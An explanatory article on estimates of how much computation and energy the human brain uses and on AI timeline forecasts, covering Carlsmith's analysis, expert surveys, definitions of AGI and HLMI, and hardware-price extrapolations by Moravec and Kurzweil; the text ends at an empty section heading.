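# When Neural Networks Could Match the Human Brain, and at What Energy Cost: Estimates and Their Use in Planning

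## What "brain-level" means, and how power and energy are counted

The human brain is the only system known to do everything that people do with their minds, and it runs on about 20 watts. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have used it as a yardstick for decades. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, made the best-known early forecasts by estimating how much computing the brain does and when computers would do as much. Both recognized that software might lag behind hardware, and addressed that too. Later researchers polled experts, or measured what AI systems can do and extended the trend. Others estimated how much power a machine with a brain's abilities would draw. The predicted dates range from this decade to the next century, and the power estimates range from tens of watts to more than the world generates. Some of that spread is real disagreement,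 but a good part comes from people using the same words for different events.

### Hardware, performance and energy

A computer counts as brain-level hardware if it does as many arithmetic operations per second as some estimate for the brain, whatever software it runs. Human-level performance means doing a stated set of tasks as well as people do, on any hardware. Energy parity means doing a task with no more energy than a person spends on it. A machine can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

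Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, each an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers). In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does. By that estimate, Fugaku provides 400 brain-equivalents of computing power, but nobody had software that would make it do what even one brain does. It also draws about 30 megawatts, or 75,000 watts per brain-equivalent. Fugaku therefore passes the hardware threshold and fails the other two. Even passing the hardware threshold depends on the estimate, because Carlsmith left a chance of up to 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, in which case Fugaku has only a small fraction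 of the computing power needed for one brain.

By contrast, image recognition takes relatively little computation. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that labels pictures, uses about 10⁹ operations on each one. People recognise roughly ten images a second, and at that rate the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of the brain estimate. Networks of this type sort pictures into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. But they fail on doctored images that fool no person, and people know far more than 1,000 categories, so their human-level performance applies only to this test. Any claim of human-level performance therefore has to specify the tasks it covers.

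Whether a chip matches the brain's energy efficiency depends on how much of the brain's power is counted, as well as on the task. Nvidia's V100, a chip for AI work, draws about 300 watts and does up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If it achieves only 1% of that rate on EfficientNet-B2, it labels 1,000 pictures a second and uses 0.3 joules on each. A 20-watt brain that recognises ten pictures a second uses 2 joules on each, about seven times as much as the chip. But the brain is also listening, remembering and maintaining balance. Carlsmith guessed that tasks like this one occupy between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, in a calculation whose inputs he called "very made-up". If only that share of the brain's power is counted, the brain uses at most 0.002 joules per picture, and the chip uses at least 150 times as much.

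The hardware threshold has its own conceptual problem, which Carlsmith explains with an analogy. If the only bridge over a river is made of steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to. One can still work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build a bridge there, though a cleverer builder might need far fewer. Similarly, Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, and the true minimum could be lower.

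### Neurons and networks

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, which branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. There it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire a spike. Carlsmith estimates that the human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and thinks the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. Learning changes synapses and some of the cells' electrical properties.

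An artificial neural network keeps the outline of this and drops most of the biology. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the neurons after it. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and they do roughly the job that the strengths of synapses do in a brain. Standard networks have no spikes. (Neuromorphic chips, which copy features of neural tissue, often put them back.)

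Training sets a network's parameters. A computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Inference is running the trained network. As a rule of thumb for language models, inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work backwards from the error to every parameter.

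So a network with 10¹¹ parameters that writes ten tokens a second needs 2×10¹² FLOP/s, or 2% of a V100's peak. Training it on 10¹³ tokens takes 6×10²⁴ operations, which would take the same V100 about 1,900 years. The chip couldn't even run the network on its own, because the parameters fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes each and it has at most 32 gigabytes of memory. FLOP/s measure only arithmetic speed, and a machine can be short of memory, or of the bandwidth to move data in and out of it, while its arithmetic units sit idle.

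Training also requires data. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, trained on about 5 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. A computer fast enough to run a brain-sized network may therefore exist long before anyone can train one. For this reason, Carlsmith warns against reading his figures as a date.

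### Watts, joules and watt-hours

FLOP measures an amount of computing, and FLOP/s measures its rate. Similarly, joules measure an amount of energy, and watts measure power, the rate of energy use. One watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy used at one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules, and a kilowatt-hour is 1,000 watt-hours.

Many comparisons between brains and machines go wrong because they confuse power with energy. A 20-watt brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour, and a server that draws 10,000 watts uses that much in 7.2 seconds. If the server does the brain's hour of work within 7.2 seconds, it has reached energy parity, even though its power is five hundred times higher. Counting the person's whole body, at about 100 watts, raises the limit to 36 seconds. Also counting the data centre's cooling and other overheads, which add 20% to the server's energy use, lowers it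 to 30 seconds.

| | Power | Energy in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 12 to 20 W | 0.3 to 0.5 kWh |
| Human body | about 100 W | about 2.4 kWh |
| One AI accelerator (a chip such as the V100 or its successors) | 300 to over 1,000 W | 7 to over 24 kWh |
| One large AI data centre | 100 million to 1 billion W | 2.4 to 24 million kWh |

A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies the body with 8.4 million joules, which averages 97 watts over 86,400 seconds. A data centre at the top of the range draws as much power as 50 million brains, or 10 million whole people.

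Dividing FLOP/s by watts gives operations per joule, the usual measure of a chip's efficiency. The V100 gets about 3×10¹¹ operations per joule at its peak. The brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 20 watts, would get 5×10¹³, about 150 times more. The 20 watts is measured, but the 10¹⁵ is a guess that could be off by a factor of a hundred or more, and the ratio would be off by the same factor.

### HLMI, full automation and AGI

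Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about work rather than the brain. The longest-running series, by the research project AI Impacts, began in 2016 with the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and, separately, about "full automation of labour". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of both questions for the 2023 round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave some respondents a less demanding definition, called "human-level machine intelligence" and also abbreviated HLMI.

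"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no standard definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses a broad one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the views of a standing panel called LEAP, uses a much stricter one. The forecasting company FutureSearch and the Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* both limit the term to mental work.

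| Term | What machines must be able to do | Physical work? | Low cost? | Deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Yes, cheaper than people | No |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, on the same terms | Yes | Yes, cheaper than people | No |
| HLMI, 2019 version (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | Yes, within the 90% | No | No |
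| AGI (Sarma and colleagues) | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | Perhaps; "most" leaves room to omit it | No | No |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | No | Yes, at most 5 times the cost of human labour | It must be on sale |
| AGI (FutureSearch) | Most purely cognitive labour, with better quality and speed | No | Yes, cheaper than people | No |
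| AGI (Astral Codex Ten) | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | No | No |

The first two rows describe nearly the same event, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Yet respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 survey. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the full automation question leaves that out and first has them consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. People may also picture physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task".

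Respondents may instead be thinking of when machines will actually hold the jobs, although both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their report, whose text language models largely drafted, by describing full automation as requiring economic deployment, a condition the survey's wording rules out. If professional reviewers can misread the question this way, some respondents probably did too.

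Robotics complicates these definitions as much as cost does. The forecasting site Metaculus includes a robotics requirement in its AGI question, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that this could make its AGI harder to build than a machine that does remote office work. But the definition is too easy in another respect, because it doesn't require long projects or scientific insight. A looser definition comes from an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, which defined AGI as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that 22.3% of them think AGI in this sense already exists, which nobody could claim of HLMI as defined in the first row.

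### Reading a date

A careful forecast is based on a curve that gives, for every year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The median date is the year when the curve passes 50%. For HLMI, the 2023 survey's curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so a headline with either year would be accurate. The 2047 date means an even chance of HLMI by then, not a prediction that it arrives that year. Someone who has to guard against an early arrival should care more about 2027.

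Each respondent gave three points, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set. The published date, 2047, is the year when the average of all the curves crosses 50%, not the answer of a typical respondent. The way the question was asked made a large difference. Respondents who named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance had a combined median 17 years away. For those who were given fixed years and supplied the probabilities, it was 34 years away. The published figure weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

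The most likely single year is usually earlier than the median, because an event can't arrive before today but can arrive very late. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), their detailed scenario of rapid progress, to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were later. The dates in Astral Codex Ten are skewed the same way, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

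Some dates assume that the event will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, conditional on its arrival before 2100. The experts' median probability for that is 80% (strictly, the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists). Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% unconditional probability of AGI by 2050. In the same way, the conditional probabilities of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become 20% and 60%. The unconditional median then falls in the late 2050s, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel's forecast seem most of a decade earlier than it is. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from separate questions.

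Almost every definition in the table concerns when AI will be able to do something, but many plans depend on when it will be used. Astral Codex Ten forecasts the delay between the two separately. It gives a 25% chance that less than 3 years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them, and a 50% chance that less than 10 years will.

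## How much computing the brain does: estimates from neuroscience

Any forecast based on brain-level hardware needs a FLOP/s figure for the brain. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers can't measure this figure directly and can only estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020), a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells, another scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, and a third counts the messages that neurons send. The fourth derives an upper limit from the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

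### Adding up the cells

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing done by the brain's cells. Events inside a cell can affect what a person does only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He splits the computing into ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and all other kinds of signalling.

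Ordinary signalling begins with spikes arriving at synapses. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second at each, there are 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second. Many earlier estimates assumed far more, often with neurons firing around 100 times a second. Carlsmith favours a lower rate mainly because spikes use so much energy. Lennie (2003) calculated the energy each spike uses and estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings can also overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. If neurons fire ten times a second, the top of the range rises tenfold.

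In the simplest model, each arrival costs one operation. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, so the computer adds one number to another. A real synapse is messier, since its effect builds up and fades over time. Sarpeshkar (2010) put the cost of modelling that at 40 operations per spike, and Carlsmith allows 100 to cover it and leave some room for surprises. The two ends of the range are then:

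- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. This looks cheap, because the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. But in this calculation a synapse costs something only when a spike arrives, whereas simulations usually update every neuron at every time step, often a thousand times a second or more. The two differences roughly cancel. The cost then depends on how elaborate a model each neuron needs, as Carlsmith's comparison of five models shows:

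| Model of one neuron | Operations per time step | Whole brain (10¹¹ neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Eugene Izhikevich's spiking neuron | 13 per millisecond | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks currents through the cell's membrane | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10⁷ per millisecond | 10²¹ FLOP/s |
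| Detailed simulation of a branching neuron (Hay and colleagues) | perhaps 10¹⁰ per millisecond | 10²⁴ FLOP/s |

Carlsmith's estimate goes no further than the third row, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks even the Hodgkin-Huxley model uses more computation than necessary. Izhikevich claims that his model needs about 1% as much computation to reproduce the same range of firing patterns, including some that simpler spiking models can't produce, such as firing that slows down under constant input.

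Carlsmith is less sure about learning. Several models of how synapses change would fit within the same range, and slow changes should take little computing because a computer needn't recalculate them at every spike. Several estimates of up to 10¹⁷ could add up to a few times 10¹⁷, but none of them is accurate to better than a factor of ten.

The remaining signals include chemicals that drift between cells, direct electrical connections and the activity of glia, cells long thought to do only maintenance. Some may well matter to thought, but Carlsmith argues that they add little to the total, because each is slower, less precise, no more common or less clearly useful than ordinary signalling. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, so if every one of them needed a full Hodgkin-Huxley model, they would add about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which would only double the top of the range. Glia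 would overturn the estimate only if each needed far more computing than a neuron, and Carlsmith found no good reason to expect that.

### Copying the brain in more detail

People who want to copy a particular brain, rather than match its abilities, arrive at much higher numbers. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of such an emulation at many levels of detail in their 2008 roadmap. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible:

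- A spiking neural network, which models when each neuron fires: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- Electrophysiology, which also models the currents and voltages within cells: 10²² FLOP/s
- The metabolome, which adds the concentrations of chemicals: 10²⁵ FLOP/s

Their full list runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10⁴³ for the random movements of single molecules.

Much of the gap between 10¹⁸ and Carlsmith's range comes from counting updates at synapses when no spike arrives. A simulation that updates 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, even if hardly any spikes arrive. Carlsmith counts operations only for the spikes, which is reasonable only if nothing at the synapse changes between them. He also suspects an error in the 10¹⁸ figure, because Sandberg and Bostrom's usual method would multiply 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 operations and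 1,000 steps a second, giving 10¹⁹.

The poll at the 2007 workshop on brain emulation is weak evidence for any of the three levels. It was informal, and people who attend such a meeting aren't a fair sample of neuroscientists. In any case, a faithful copy of a brain may include much detail that doesn't affect what the brain can do.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method starts with a computer that already does the work of one part of the brain, and multiplies its FLOP/s by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part. This gives an estimate without deciding which cellular details matter.

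The retina, the layer of nerve tissue that does the first stage of vision, is a natural place to start because researchers can control the light that goes in and record the spikes that come out along the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations a second. But Carlsmith points out that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to different lighting.

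Newer estimates come from deep networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve. One network, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, predicted spikes in a salamander's retina with a correlation above 0.7, compared with the retina's own reliability of 0.8. Such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover the million or so ganglion cells in a human eye, which is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

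The scaling factor from the retina to the whole brain is between 10³ and 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

| Retina estimate | Whole brain, scaled by 10³ | Whole brain, scaled by 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10⁹ calculations a second | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
| Deep networks: 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

Estimates scaled up from the retina differ by a factor of 10⁸. The choice of scaling accounts for a factor of 10³, and disagreement about the retina accounts for the other 10⁵. So although the retina is the best-understood circuit available, estimates based on it are more uncertain than those from the mechanistic method.

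The high figures may come largely from inefficient models. Nobody has shown that the deep networks need all their operations, and much simpler models also do well. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a simpler model whose predictions had an 80% correlation with a ganglion cell's response to a film. The cell's own responses to repeated showings had a correlation of 85 to 90%. This isn't a direct comparison with the deep networks, because the experiments differ, but it suggests that much of the extra computing adds little accuracy. The retina also may not represent the rest of the brain well, because it is more specialised and changes less with experience. Carlsmith treats the deep-network figures as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low.

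The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is perhaps more representative. Image-recognition networks are among the best predictors of its activity. One such network, EfficientNet-B2, needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s if the visual cortex only classified images. But it also takes part in movement, prediction and learning. Carlsmith guesses that classifying images uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, which raises the total to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The estimate has to rise further to allow for the mistakes that networks make and people don't.

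Carlsmith regards the comparison of the visual cortex with neural networks as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low. Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with networks for images, speech and translation, and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Like Carlsmith's comparison, his estimate depends on a guess about how much of the brain each task uses.

### Counting messages

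Large computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. To measure how fast a computer moves data, computer scientists have it search a huge random network, following links from one point until it has reached the rest. The benchmark score is the number of links it follows each second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS).

A brain can't run the benchmark, but its score in traversed edges per second (TEPS) can be estimated by treating neurons as points in a network, synapses as links, and each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversal. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and gets 0.18 to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS. The top machine on the benchmark in November 2014, a supercomputer called Sequoia, reached 0.23×10¹⁴ TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

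This calculation ignores messages within neurons and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the search. It also compares networks of different shapes, because the benchmark's networks have 32 links per point and the brain has thousands per neuron. AI Impacts expects the shape to make little difference, since the time a search takes depends mostly on the total number of links.

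To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts used the ratio between the two in eight supercomputers, which gives 0.9 to 33.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. This conversion is the weakest step because it assumes that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as those machines, which AI Impacts hasn't investigated. If the machines had more arithmetic capacity than they could use, the result is too high. John Gustafson, then a director at Intel's research laboratories, complained of this excess, saying that manufacturers had made arithmetic so fast that its speed predicted little about real performance.

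The measure is a weak check on Carlsmith's estimates of computation, although AI Impacts presents it as relatively independent of such estimates. The measure and Carlsmith's estimates both start by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate, so an error in either number would throw off both in the same direction. The measure is more useful as a separate requirement for how fast a computer must move data.

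### How much a single neuron computes

The biggest disagreement in the mechanistic method is over dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. In simple models, they act as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In real neurons, inputs that arrive together on a branch can have a larger or smaller effect than their sum, and branches can produce spikes of their own. In one set of measurements in live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

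Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that modeling this needn't take much computation. Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 operations and applying one non-linear function takes 10, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up its own 100 and applies its own function, and the cell then combines the ten results in the same way. The total rises only to 1,120, although the neuron can compute more interesting things. Because a tree can't have more branching points than inputs, even the most elaborate version takes only about eleven times as many operations as the simple one.

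However, the argument assumes that the computer processes every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's own budget counts computation only for spikes. If most synapses are silent and the computer still has to update 100 branches every millisecond, the computation required could increase a hundredfold.

Beniaguev and colleagues provided the main evidence for a far higher figure. They trained deep networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage and spikes of a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron. Accurate predictions required seven layers of 128 channels each. A single hidden layer was enough when they removed the currents through NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage. The seven-layer network does about 10⁷ multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond, or 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top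 of Carlsmith's range.

*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) cites their result to argue that the simplest artificial neurons drastically simplify real ones.

Carlsmith suspected in 2020 that a smaller network could match the simulated neuron, and he was right. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that matched the same neuron to the same standard of accuracy with 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million in the original network. A version that first adds up neighbouring inputs on each branch needed about 8,000. The model needs fewer parameters because it has a few internal memories that fade over time, as a cell's voltage does, so it doesn't have to re-examine a long stretch of past input at every step.

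The parameter count can be roughly converted to operations. If each of the 8,000 parameters requires two operations every millisecond, one neuron needs 1.6×10⁷ FLOP/s and the brain 1.6×10¹⁸. That is about a thousand times lower than the high estimate but still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Some of the complexity is also real, because the predictions got much worse when Spieler and colleagues simplified how the model combines its inputs.

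A brain may not need such accuracy. Predicting a neuron's every spike to the millisecond may take more computing than the neuron itself can do, just as predicting a hurricane can take a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, to teach a single living neuron a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

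Neurons look much simpler in recordings from living animals. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested how well the sum of other neurons' separate influences predicts a neuron's activity, ignoring the effects of combinations. His model is mathematically the same as a standard artificial neuron. It would fail completely on a cell that fired only when exactly one of two inputs was active, because neither input alone predicts whether the cell fires.

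The model used only 214 inputs to explain over 90% of the typical neuron's variability among 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. It explained 91% with 108 inputs in the visual cortex, but 62% in the roundworm *C. elegans*. An artificial neuron with 214 inputs, updated every 30 milliseconds as in the hippocampus recordings, needs about 14,000 FLOP/s, so 10¹¹ of them would need 1.4×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is close to Carlsmith's central figure, though Lynn makes no estimate for the brain.

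These results don't refute the detailed models. Lynn chose each neuron's inputs by how well they predicted its activity, without knowing which cells were connected to it. A neighbour that receives similar input may already have done the same complicated calculation, so a simple model could predict the neuron's activity from the neighbour's without repeating that calculation. Lynn also used time windows of 30 milliseconds, compared with one millisecond in the detailed models. And Beniaguev and colleagues fed their simulated neuron random input, which may bring out abilities that a neuron seldom uses in a living brain. But Lynn's findings concern what neurons do while an animal is behaving, which is a reason to give the lower figures more weight.

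Carlsmith counted the success of artificial networks, whose units are very simple, as some evidence that biological neurons needn't be complicated either. But *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) compared networks that had the same total number of parameters but units of varying complexity, and found that moderately complex units worked best. On a text-prediction task, quadrupling the parameter budget for the main layer changed the best design from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25 each. So simple units aren't obviously the best choice, and the brain may benefit from its complicated ones. The finding concerns how to divide a given budget among units, though, and doesn't imply that the brain's total budget is larger.

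### Noise, redundancy and lower figures

All of these estimates may also be too high, because they assume that a computer has to model every neuron. Brains are noisy, and groups of neurons often carry overlapping information. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) notes that researchers can usefully treat neurons as on-off units despite their complexity, with populations of them representing information and suppressing errors. A digital computer has little noise to suppress, so it might do the same work with fewer units.

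Noise is hard to tell from signal. A neuron that responds differently to the same picture shown twice may be unreliable, or it may be responding to something the experimenter didn't control, such as the animal's attention. Several experts told Carlsmith that noise should limit how much computing the brain does, but he couldn't turn the idea into a number.

A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives shows why it is hard to tell how much biological detail a model needs. The circuit produces rhythms that move the stomach muscles, and in simulations very different settings of the neurons and synapses produce nearly the same rhythm. A program that only had to produce that rhythm could therefore leave out most of the biology. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, says that the biological details help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't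 do. A simplified model can therefore pass one test but fail at something its builders didn't know to test for.

Some of Carlsmith's experts gave another reason for low figures. A neuron takes in perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and sends out far fewer, so it seems unlikely to do much computing in between. But a small input can still require a lot of computing. Factoring one number of about 800 bits, for example, took some 900 years of processor time. Neurons don't appear to be factoring large numbers, though, and Carlsmith thinks there may be a good argument here that nobody has yet spelled out.

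Evidence from whole animals hasn't settled how much computing the brain does. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. The obstacle was that researchers didn't know enough about what the cells do, rather than a shortage of FLOP/s, so the failure supports neither high nor low estimates.

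### Enough, but not equivalent

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed. He bases this on personal probabilities, not a formula. By his estimate, the chance that 10¹⁵ is too little could be nearly one half, so it would be unwise to treat that figure as a known threshold.

He finds the arguments for figures below his range stronger than those for figures above it. One reason is that he is estimating how much computing would be enough, and a single adequate model can show that a given amount is enough. Showing that a computer needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s would mean ruling out every program that uses less, including ones that work nothing like a brain.

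This is also why Carlsmith avoids calling any number the brain's "equivalent". He distinguishes several things people might mean by the word. One is the least computing that could do the brain's tasks by any method. Another is the least that could do them in a brain-like way, which requires someone to decide how brain-like is enough. A third is the least for a system that engineers could actually find and train. People might also mean a comparison based on counting similar parts in the brain and a computer. That method can be badly wrong, and can overstate even an ordinary computer chip's FLOP/s when applied to the chip's parts.

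The minimum computing needed to match the brain by any method could be far below 10¹⁵, since evolution had to build the brain from cells, with limited energy, and could never start over. Christiano thinks that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If so, a machine that has to match people at everything can't use much less computing than the brain's methods require.

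## Dates derived from brain-sized computers

To turn a FLOP/s figure for the brain into a date, a forecaster picks a budget, works out how much computing it buys today, and extends the past fall in prices until the same money buys enough. If prices fall at a steady rate, the calculation is:

year = starting year + (years per tenfold gain) × log₁₀(FLOP/s needed ÷ FLOP/s the budget buys at the start)

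Suppose that $1 million buys 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and ten times as much every 3.7 years. If a brain takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, $1 million would buy a brain-sized computer after three tenfold gains, which take about 11 years, so the date is 2019. If each tenfold gain takes 6.4 years instead, the date is 2027.

Each tenfold change in the brain figure moves the date by a fixed number of years at a given rate, so even a large error in that figure moves the date only moderately. The dates for the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, are 15 years apart at the faster rate and 26 at the slower one. An error in the rate matters more the further away the target is.

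### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec came to this method because his computers were too slow. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe couldn't do even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

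*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) estimated that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of a million, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. The gap was still open twenty years later. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain's computing power was equivalent to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The best supercomputers of the time managed a few times 10¹² and cost tens of millions of dollars. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the hardware needed to match the brain in the 2020s.

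That forecast came true for arithmetic but not for memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2025 at $2,000 and does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. (An instruction isn't quite the same as a floating-point operation, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.) Moravec thought the brain needed about 100 terabytes of memory, and the card has 32 gigabytes, roughly 3,000 times less. That much hard disk storage is fairly cheap, but hard disks are far too slow to supply data as fast as the card can process it.

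Kurzweil was more aggressive, forecasting in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2019 and that software would take another ten years to reach human level. According to a table of such estimates from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result is 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. A $1,000 graphics card in 2019 did about 10¹³ FLOP/s, which was 2,000 times too slow. Per dollar, the RTX 5090 is still about 400 times short of his forecast.

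Moravec's hardware forecast succeeded and Kurzweil's failed mainly because they used different estimates of the brain's computing power. Neither outcome shows which estimate is right, because computers can reach a predicted speed on time even if that speed has nothing to do with intelligence. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level software by 2029 is still unresolved. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used similar reasoning to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, and that forecast is also unresolved.

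### When an emulation becomes affordable

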